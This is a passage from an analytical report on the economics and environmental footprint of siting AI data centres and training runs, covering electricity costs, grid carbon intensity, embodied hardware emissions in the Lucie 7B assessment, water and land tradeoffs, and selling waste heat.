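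Copying a half-trained model between sites takes little energy, but a developer who moved a run from week to week to follow the cleanest grid would need a second cluster ready at each destination, and one of the two would always be idle.

### What a builder pays

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that energy made up 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing leading models. Chips, other equipment and staff made up nearly all the rest. More recent costs suggest a similar share. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for NVIDIA's products. The table spreads that cost over time, assuming that the chips last five years, everything else lasts 15, the site runs at full power, and electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out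 staff and interest.

| Item | Cost | Per year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA chips and equipment | $35 billion | $7.0 billion | 79% |
| Buildings, power, cooling and the rest | $20 billion | $1.3 billion | 15% |
| Electricity | 8.76 TWh a year | $0.5 billion | 6% |

Huang has a reason to quote a high figure for customer spending. Some analysts put the total closer to $35 billion. If the split between chips and buildings were the same, electricity would be about 9 percent.

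An electricity price difference of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to $175 million a year for this campus, or 2 percent of its annual cost. Leaving a finished campus idle for a month wastes nearly $700 million of chip and building life, as much as that price difference costs in four years. A company that hasn't bought its chips yet avoids this waste, but by waiting it still gives up income and lets competitors train first.

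By the same arithmetic, a carbon price would be a weak incentive. Running the campus on hydropower at 20 g/kWh instead of gas power at 400 would avoid 3.3 million tonnes a year on a location basis. At $100 a tonne, that is worth $333 million, the cost of about two idle weeks. A company that paid this price for every tonne would still choose a gas-fired site if it opened a year earlier than the clean one, at least if it looked only at the first few years. Because delay costs so much, a government that wants data centres on a clean grid could attract them more effectively by connecting them sooner than by subsidising their electricity.

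### Power prices, taxes and the wait for a connection

Electricity in the cleanest regions is often cheap, so the 2-cent premium in the example may be a saving. Before grid fees and taxes, wholesale prices in 2024 averaged about €80 per MWh in Germany, €58 in France, €46 in Finland and around €25 in the north of Sweden and Norway. American industrial customers paid an average of about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour that year, including fees.

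Taxes can undo much of that advantage. Sweden ended its reduced electricity tax for data centres in July 2023. The ordinary rate in 2026 is 3 to 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on the region, which is about the same as the wholesale price in the north. Finland's government decided in 2025 to move data centres out of its lowest electricity tax band, which adds about 2 euro cents per kilowatt-hour.

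Many American states compete for data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption was worth $928 million to the industry in the 2023 fiscal year. At a 6 percent rate, the exemption on $35 billion of chips saves $2.1 billion, as much as paying 2 cents less per kilowatt-hour for electricity would save over 12 years. Companies replace chips every few years, so they can claim the exemption repeatedly. A company that moves from Virginia to an American state without the exemption loses this saving, but one that moves to Sweden doesn't, because companies in Europe can generally reclaim the value-added tax on equipment.

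A cool climate lets a company run more computers on the same grid connection. *Green AI Carbon Optimizer* lists a PUE of 1.10 for Amazon's Stockholm region and 1.35 for Singapore, so the same computers need about a fifth less electricity in Stockholm. Electricity is 6 percent of the total cost, so this saves only about 1 percent. But where the grid connection limits the size of a site, a company with a one-gigawatt connection could run 741 megawatts of computers at a PUE of 1.35 and 909 at 1.10, which is 23 percent more.

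Connecting to the grid is usually the hardest part. Northern Virginia's utility, Dominion Energy, warned in 2024 that the largest new data centres could wait up to seven years for a connection. Evertiq's *Ny EY-rapport* (2026), an article in Swedish on a study by the consultancy EY, reports that grid limits could delay about a fifth of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide for completion by 2030. EY compared 19 European countries as locations for new data centres and placed Sweden in the top group, citing its fossil-free electricity, competitive prices and cool climate. One of the study's co-authors says that for some AI data centres, fossil-free power, grid capacity and room to expand matter more than being close to users.

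EY also expects data centres to use over 8 percent of Sweden's electricity by 2035, 9 percent of Norway's and 13 percent of Denmark's. That demand will lengthen the short grid queues that made the Nordic countries attractive. Norway has already stopped reserving grid capacity for new projects until August 2027.

A company that can't wait for a grid connection may generate its own power, as xAI did in Memphis, and other companies are doing the same. Feldscher (2026) reports in *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers* that the AI data centres now under construction in the United States could cause hundreds of millions of tons of emissions in the coming years.

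### Where American operators have built

*The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 by Dominici and a team at Harvard, gives the most detailed map of large US data centres. No public list of these sites exists, so the team compiled one of 403 sites and checked each against satellite images. They then estimated each site's electricity use between May 2024 and April 2025, and calculated its emissions based on the power plants on its regional grid. They couldn't observe how hard each site was working, so they estimated total electricity use as a range, from 68 to 99 TWh. Their central estimate of emissions is 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as Denmark emits.

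The study is often quoted for a finding that its final version reversed. An earlier draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, estimated emissions of more than 52 million tons and a carbon intensity 52 percent above the national average of 369 g/kWh. In the published version, the data centres' electricity averages 314 g/kWh, below a national average of 348, according to EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2*.

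| | Draft | Published version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 94 TWh | 82 TWh |
| Share from fossil fuels | almost 60% | about 54% |
| Emissions | more than 52 million tons | 25.7 million tonnes |
| Carbon intensity | about 560 g/kWh | 314 g/kWh |
| US average used for comparison | 369 g/kWh | 348 g/kWh |

Emissions halved between the two versions, although electricity use and the fossil share fell only a little. The draft's figures imply that the fossil-fuelled plants emitted about 925 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to the rate of a coal plant. The published version's figures imply about 580, which roughly fits its fuel mix of 38 percent gas and 15 percent coal, so the lower estimate is much more believable.

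American operators have therefore built on grids slightly cleaner than the national average, though nowhere near as clean as Sweden's, mostly because of where their sites are. Virginia, whose region has many nuclear reactors, has 142 of the 403 sites and uses about 21 TWh, a quarter of the total. Oregon, which has plentiful hydropower, uses 11 TWh, followed by Ohio with 9 and Iowa with 7. About a quarter of the demand was on grids dirtier than the national average, and generating a kilowatt-hour in Wyoming emitted more than twice as much carbon as in Oregon.

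Clean power was probably not the reason for these choices. Northern Virginia became the centre of the industry because internet companies had connected their networks there since the 1990s, and its tax exemption continued to attract them. *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (2026), an article in *Nature Cities*, attributes the national pattern to the two factors in its title. Former coal and industrial areas tend to have land next to high-capacity power lines, which is what builders need most.

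The Harvard figures use average carbon intensity. The picture is worse with marginal intensity, since the EPA's non-baseload rate for Virginia's region is more than double the average. The study also covers all computing at these sites, because the records don't separate out AI, and it ends before most of the recent construction.

The Environmental Change Institute at Oxford describes climate-focused research that recommends Texas, Nebraska, Montana and South Dakota for new AI servers because they have abundant wind or sun and less strain on their water. None of the four is among the leading states in the Harvard study. The advice depends on companies building new wind and solar plants there, since the Texas electricity that Olmo 3 used was no cleaner than the average in the Harvard sample.

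Most computing worldwide also runs on grids with middling carbon intensity. Allianz Trade's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* notes that the largest clusters of data centres are in the United States and China, whose grids are more than ten times as carbon-intensive as those of Norway and Sweden. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* puts average European emissions at 263 grams for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers, counting the electricity used for cooling. This is lower than in the US or China, but only modestly, because Europe's data centres are concentrated around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, and only Paris has a very clean grid.

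### AI sites in low-carbon countries

In 2025 and 2026, companies announced several AI data centres in the countries with the cleanest grids. The table lists the main ones, with their announced sizes and schedules.

| Country | Site and company | Size | Schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | Near Narvik (Nscale and Aker) | 230 MW, later up to 520 MW | announced July 2025, 100,000 chips planned by the end of 2026 |
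| Sweden | Strängnäs (Brookfield) | 750 MW | announced June 2025, built over 10 to 15 years |
| Sweden | Borlänge (Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter) | 23 MW | announced February 2026, opening planned for 2027 |
| Finland | Mäntsälä (Nebius) | 75 MW | operating |
| Finland | Lappeenranta (Nebius) | 310 MW | announced 2026, first capacity planned for 2027 |
| France | Fouju, near Paris (MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI and NVIDIA) | 1,400 MW | announced May 2025, opening planned for 2028 |
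| France | Bruyères-le-Châtel (Mistral AI) | 44 MW | opening planned for 2026 |
| Canada | Kamloops, British Columbia (Bell) | 7 MW | opened 2025 |
| Canada | Rimouski, Quebec (Telus) | small at first | opened September 2025 |

The first stages total about 2.8 gigawatts, three-quarters of it at Fouju and Strängnäs, where construction will take years. Only Mäntsälä, Kamloops and Rimouski were running at the end of 2025. By September 2025, OpenAI and its partners had announced American sites with nearly 7 gigawatts for their Stargate programme alone, and the first, in Texas, was already in use.

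Narvik, in northern Norway, is the best test of whether a large AI company will send its computing north. The developers announced the site with OpenAI as the first customer, and in September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent capacity there for about $6.2 billion over five years. The site's 230 megawatts would run 100,000 recent-generation chips, enough for a very large training run. The rent is so high that the local power price can only have been a small part of the attraction. The site also had power available soon.

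Not all of this capacity will train models. Bell designed the Kamloops site for inference, and Mistral's French site also has to serve European customers who want their data kept in Europe. Governments' desire for domestic computing capacity has driven several of these projects at least as much as clean electricity has, most openly in France and Canada.

Training in Canada doesn't guarantee clean power either. The largest AI campus proposed in the country, Wonder Valley in Alberta, would eventually draw 7.5 gigawatts, more than twice as much as the first stages of all the sites in the table together. Its developers plan to generate the electricity from natural gas.

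## What emissions and other costs remain on a low-carbon grid

Moving a training run to a cleaner grid doesn't change its embodied emissions, which come from manufacturing the hardware, so they make up a larger share of the run's total emissions.

To calculate a training run's share of manufacturing emissions, *LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the emissions from making each piece of hardware by the time the run used it, then divides by the hardware's working life. If a chip and its part of a server took 500 kg of CO2e to make and last 50,000 hours, each hour of training on that chip accounts for 10 grams. If they last half as long, each hour accounts for 20 grams.

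### The Lucie 7B assessment

Lucie 7B is an open language model with 7 billion parameters from a French consortium. It trained for about three months on the section of the supercomputer Jean Zay that has 1,456 H100 chips in 364 servers. In *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, Marc Léobet and colleagues counted the emissions from the hardware as well as from the section's 10,299 MWh of electricity a year.

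| Source | Emissions from manufacture (t) | Assumed life (years) | Tonnes per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servers and chips | 748 | 10 | 74.8 |
| Data storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 |
| Cooling system | 612 | 20 | 30.6 |
| Power equipment | 268 | 25 | 10.7 |
| Refrigerant leaks and diesel | – | – | 18.0 |
| All of the above | 2,169 | – | 194.2 |
| Electricity at 21.7 g/kWh | – | – | 223.5 |

The section's yearly emissions total about 418 tonnes, or 36.7 grams per chip-hour, and hardware and leaks account for 46 percent of them. Lucie used 574,564 chip-hours, 5 percent of the section's yearly work, so its training emitted 21.1 tonnes, about 11 from electricity and 10 from everything else. Léobet and colleagues left out the building, which is over 50 years old, and any failed runs or experiments before the final run.

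The next table shows the same machines on other grids. The second French row uses Electricity Maps' life-cycle figure, which is more comparable to the hardware estimates.

| Grid | g/kWh | Electricity (t a year) | Hardware and leaks (t a year) | Hardware share | Lucie's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, direct | 21.7 | 224 | 194 | 46% | 21 t |
| France, life-cycle | 32 | 330 | 194 | 37% | 26 t |
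| United States | 369 | 3,800 | 194 | 5% | 200 t |
| India | 705 | 7,261 | 194 | 3% | 376 t |

Moving the run from the average US grid to France cuts its operational emissions by 94 percent and its total emissions by 90 percent. Emissions from manufacturing the hardware reduce the percentage saved only slightly, but they make up nearly half of what remains.

Hardware's share is larger in other estimates. Morand and colleagues calculated it for 234 models and found a range of 12 to 58 percent, with a median of 23 percent. Their figures for GPT-4 imply about 58 grams of embodied emissions per chip-hour, more than three times the 17 grams at Jean Zay. They must have assumed a shorter working life for the hardware, heavier servers, or both.

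### How much depends on the hardware's life

Léobet and colleagues assume the servers and chips last ten years, six in intensive computing and four in lighter work. That follows practice at Jean Zay, but it is long by commercial standards. Google's assessment of its own AI chips, *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), uses six years. Physics laboratories also keep machines well past their warranty, but *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025) reports that fewer than 10 percent of the processors running software for ATLAS, a particle experiment at CERN, are over ten years old.

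The table shortens the life of Jean Zay's servers and chips and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Life of servers and chips | Hardware and leaks (t a year) | Share in France (21.7 g/kWh) | Share at the US average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 194 | 46% | 5% |
| 6 years | 244 | 52% | 6% |
| 4 years | 306 | 58% | 7% |
| 3 years | 369 | 62% | 9% |

Six years is arguably the better figure for Lucie, because the model was trained while the chips were in heavy use, and they will do less work later. Using six years raises the run's total from 21.1 to 23.6 tonnes.

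The data on manufacturing emissions are also uncertain. Léobet and colleagues used 164 kg per H100, an eighth of the 1,312 kg that NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives for an eight-chip board. NVIDIA's figure covers emissions only up to the factory gate, so it excludes disposal. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimate 225 kg per H100, mainly because they attribute 176 kg to memory, compared with NVIDIA's 68 kg. Using their estimate would add only 9 tonnes a year at Jean Zay.

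The rest of the server matters more. Léobet and colleagues assume 1,400 kg for each server without its four chips, or 350 kg per chip, which brings the total for a chip and its share of the server to 514 kg. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, uses 885.5 kg for the same total. With that figure and a three-year life, hardware and leaks would account for 71 percent of Jean Zay's emissions in France, but only 13 percent at the US average grid carbon intensity.

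Making newer chips emits more carbon. Climatiq's *HGX* entry for the successor board, with eight B200 chips, gives 2,274 kg. But the new board's peak speed is 2.25 times the old one's, so its manufacturing emissions per unit of computing are about a quarter lower.

### When a move justifies new machines

A developer choosing between two sites where the machines already exist should ignore embodied emissions, because manufacturing the machines has already released them. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026) describes counting them in such a choice as the "sunk-carbon fallacy". A scheduler that adds a share of manufacturing emissions to each job may pick an old, inefficient server because that server's share is small. The job then uses more electricity, and no manufacturing emissions are avoided.

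*Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025) defends counting the manufacturing share because this encourages computing centres to keep machines longer and buy fewer. That is a reason to count it when buying hardware, but a weak reason to send a particular job to a worse machine. *On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon* (2023) notes that embodied estimates are less accurate than operational ones, and that adding the two across companies counts some emissions twice, since a chip factory's operational emissions are part of its customers' embodied emissions.

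Moving training to a clean site adds emissions from new equipment if a company leaves usable machines idle and buys replacements. Building a copy of Jean Zay's H100 section, including storage, cooling and power equipment, would emit 2,169 tonnes. The table shows how long the copy would have to run in Sweden, at 21 g/kWh, before the emissions saved on electricity offset that amount.

| Old grid | g/kWh | Saving (t a year) | Time to repay new servers and chips only | Time to repay the whole installation |
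| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 705 | 7,044 | 1.3 months | 3.7 months |
| United States | 369 | 3,584 | 2.5 months | 7.3 months |
| Great Britain | 176 | 1,596 | 5.6 months | 16 months |
| France | 32 | 113 | 6.6 years | 19 years |

Moving from a coal- or gas-heavy grid to a low-carbon one therefore offsets the emissions from making a complete set of new equipment well within the equipment's life, though a new building would lengthen the time needed. Moving between two clean grids doesn't offset them. If a company built an installation for one three-month run and then abandoned it, the grids would have to differ by about 840 g/kWh to offset its emissions, which is more than the difference between India and Sweden.

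The savings in the table are calculated from average carbon intensities and assume that the old machines stay off. If other power plants' extra output cancelled 90 percent of the saving, it would take six years to offset the emissions from making the whole installation in the US case. If another customer took over the old chips, electricity use on the old grid wouldn't fall, and the new site's computing would be additional.

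Morand and colleagues warn that moving data centres to cleaner grids could shorten the life of the sites left behind, but they don't estimate by how much. Based on Jean Zay's figures, a company that abandoned its cooling and power equipment after ten years would waste about 470 tonnes of embodied emissions. Moving from the United States to Sweden would save that much in seven weeks.

Companies also have more reason to keep their machines longer on clean grids. If new chips could do Jean Zay's work with half the electricity, the emissions saved at the US average would match those from making the new servers and chips in about five months. In France, this would take nearly seven years. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) also supports keeping machines longer on clean grids, as does *CarbonSim* (2026), a simulation of hardware upgrades, which finds the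 case strongest when the machines are lightly used. There is less reason to keep old machines where clean power is scarce, because inefficient chips take electricity that other customers could use.

### Water

Data centres evaporate water to cool their machines, and power plants use water to produce the electricity. Jean Zay evaporates about 1,500 cubic metres a year, or 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.25 to 0.30 in a 2025 survey of French data centres. Léobet and colleagues credit the low figure to a cooling loop that works with water as warm as 30 °C.

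The published estimate of Lucie's water use is 76 cubic metres, which is 5 percent of the water for the whole supercomputer. But the H100 section uses less than half of the supercomputer's electricity, and allocating the water in proportion to electricity gives about 36 cubic metres. Power plants used far more water to generate the run's 520 MWh, about 450 cubic metres at the 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour that the utility EDF reports for its generation.

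Attenni, Moawad and colleagues (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Shifting to Reduce Carbon, Water, and Land Use Footprints*, collected factors for carbon, water and land. Applied to a 10 GWh training run, they give:

| Electricity from | Emissions (t) | Water (cubic metres) | Land (hectares) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 8,200 | 18,000 | 10 |
| Gas | 4,900 | 11,000 | 12 |
| Solar | 390 | 13,900 | 17 |
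| Hydropower | 240 | 170,000 | 7 |
| Nuclear | 120 | 19,600 | 0.1 |
| Wind | 115 | 0 | 61 |

Hydropower's water use is high because water evaporates from reservoirs. The figure of 17 litres per kilowatt-hour comes from a 2011 report on US power plants and is probably too high for Norway or Quebec, where summers are cooler. Like average carbon intensity, it is an average that doesn't measure how much a training run adds. A reservoir loses about as much water whether or not a training run uses the electricity, while a coal plant's cooling towers evaporate more water when the plant generates more.

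A cool climate reduces the water that the data centre itself needs. Microsoft's site in Texas uses 1.82 litres for each kilowatt-hour that reaches its computers, and its site in Sweden uses 0.16. Using a litre of water also matters more in a dry part of Texas than in northern Sweden, but Attenni and colleagues don't account for this difference.

### Conflicts between carbon, water and land

Attenni and colleagues simulated moving a week of cloud jobs between regions to minimise carbon, water or land use, or all three with equal weight. They used two sets of jobs: very short web tasks in four Microsoft regions, and data-analysis jobs in five Amazon regions. Both groups of regions included one in Sweden. The changes are for a winter week, compared with running each job where it started.

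| Jobs and goal | Carbon | Water | Land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web tasks, least carbon | −91% | +129% | +15% |
| Web tasks, least water | +43% | −56% | −6% |
| Web tasks, least land | +23% | −46% | −45% |
| Web tasks, all three | +23% | −47% | −46% |
| Data analysis, least carbon | −52% | +88% | −20% |
| Data analysis, least water | +4% | −34% | +19% |
| Data analysis, least land | +28% | −11% | −37% |
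| Data analysis, all three | +1% | −3% | −17% |

Minimizing carbon emissions sharply raised water use in both sets, because the jobs went to a grid with a lot of hydropower. The paper's text gives the first increase as about 40 percent, but its detailed results give 129 percent. The text also describes the equal weighting as a balanced reduction in all three, but in the detailed results it raised the web tasks' carbon emissions by 23 percent and left those of the data analysis about the same.

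None of the jobs trained a model, but the conflict comes from the electricity mix, so it would apply to training too. How serious it is depends on the figure used for hydropower's water use, and a much lower figure for Sweden would remove most of the increase.

The land figure for wind, 61 hectares, also needs careful interpretation because it seems to average the ground under the turbines with the area of the whole wind farm, most of which farmers can still use. Nuclear power has low carbon emissions and land use, and it uses about as much water as coal, so a grid like France's avoids most of these conflicts.

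Location makes almost no difference to metal use, because nearly all of it occurs in making the hardware. Estimates of metal use are also less certain than estimates of carbon. *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the French environment agency ADEME, reports that a detailed analysis of one chip's materials changed the chip's carbon estimate by less than 2 percent, but changed some estimates of its mineral and metal use by up to 33 percent.

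### Selling the waste heat

A data centre near a town can sell some of the heat that a training run gives off. Jean Zay supplies about 6,500 MWh of heat a year to a district heating network, which pipes hot water to buildings. This is enough to heat roughly 1,500 new homes. The heat supplied equals about 30 percent of the supercomputer's electricity use, although Léobet and colleagues give the reused share as 37 percent. In winter, the share can reach 80 percent.

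The reported carbon total leaves out the heat recovered from Jean Zay, as the accounting method requires. If that heat replaced heat from gas boilers, which emit about 220 g/kWh, it would avoid some 1,400 tonnes a year, three times the emissions from all of Jean Zay's electricity. Lucie's share would be about 34 tonnes, more than the 21.1 tonnes its training emitted. The real saving is probably smaller, because the local heating network also uses geothermal heat, and the 36 °C water leaving the computers usually needs a heat pump to warm older buildings.

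Selling a data centre's heat favours cold places with heating networks, which include many Nordic towns. The data centre at Mäntsälä in Finland already heats nearby homes. Selling heat doesn't in itself favour clean grids, because a data centre on a coal-heavy grid gives off just as much. A site beside a remote dam may have cleaner electricity but nobody close enough to buy the heat.
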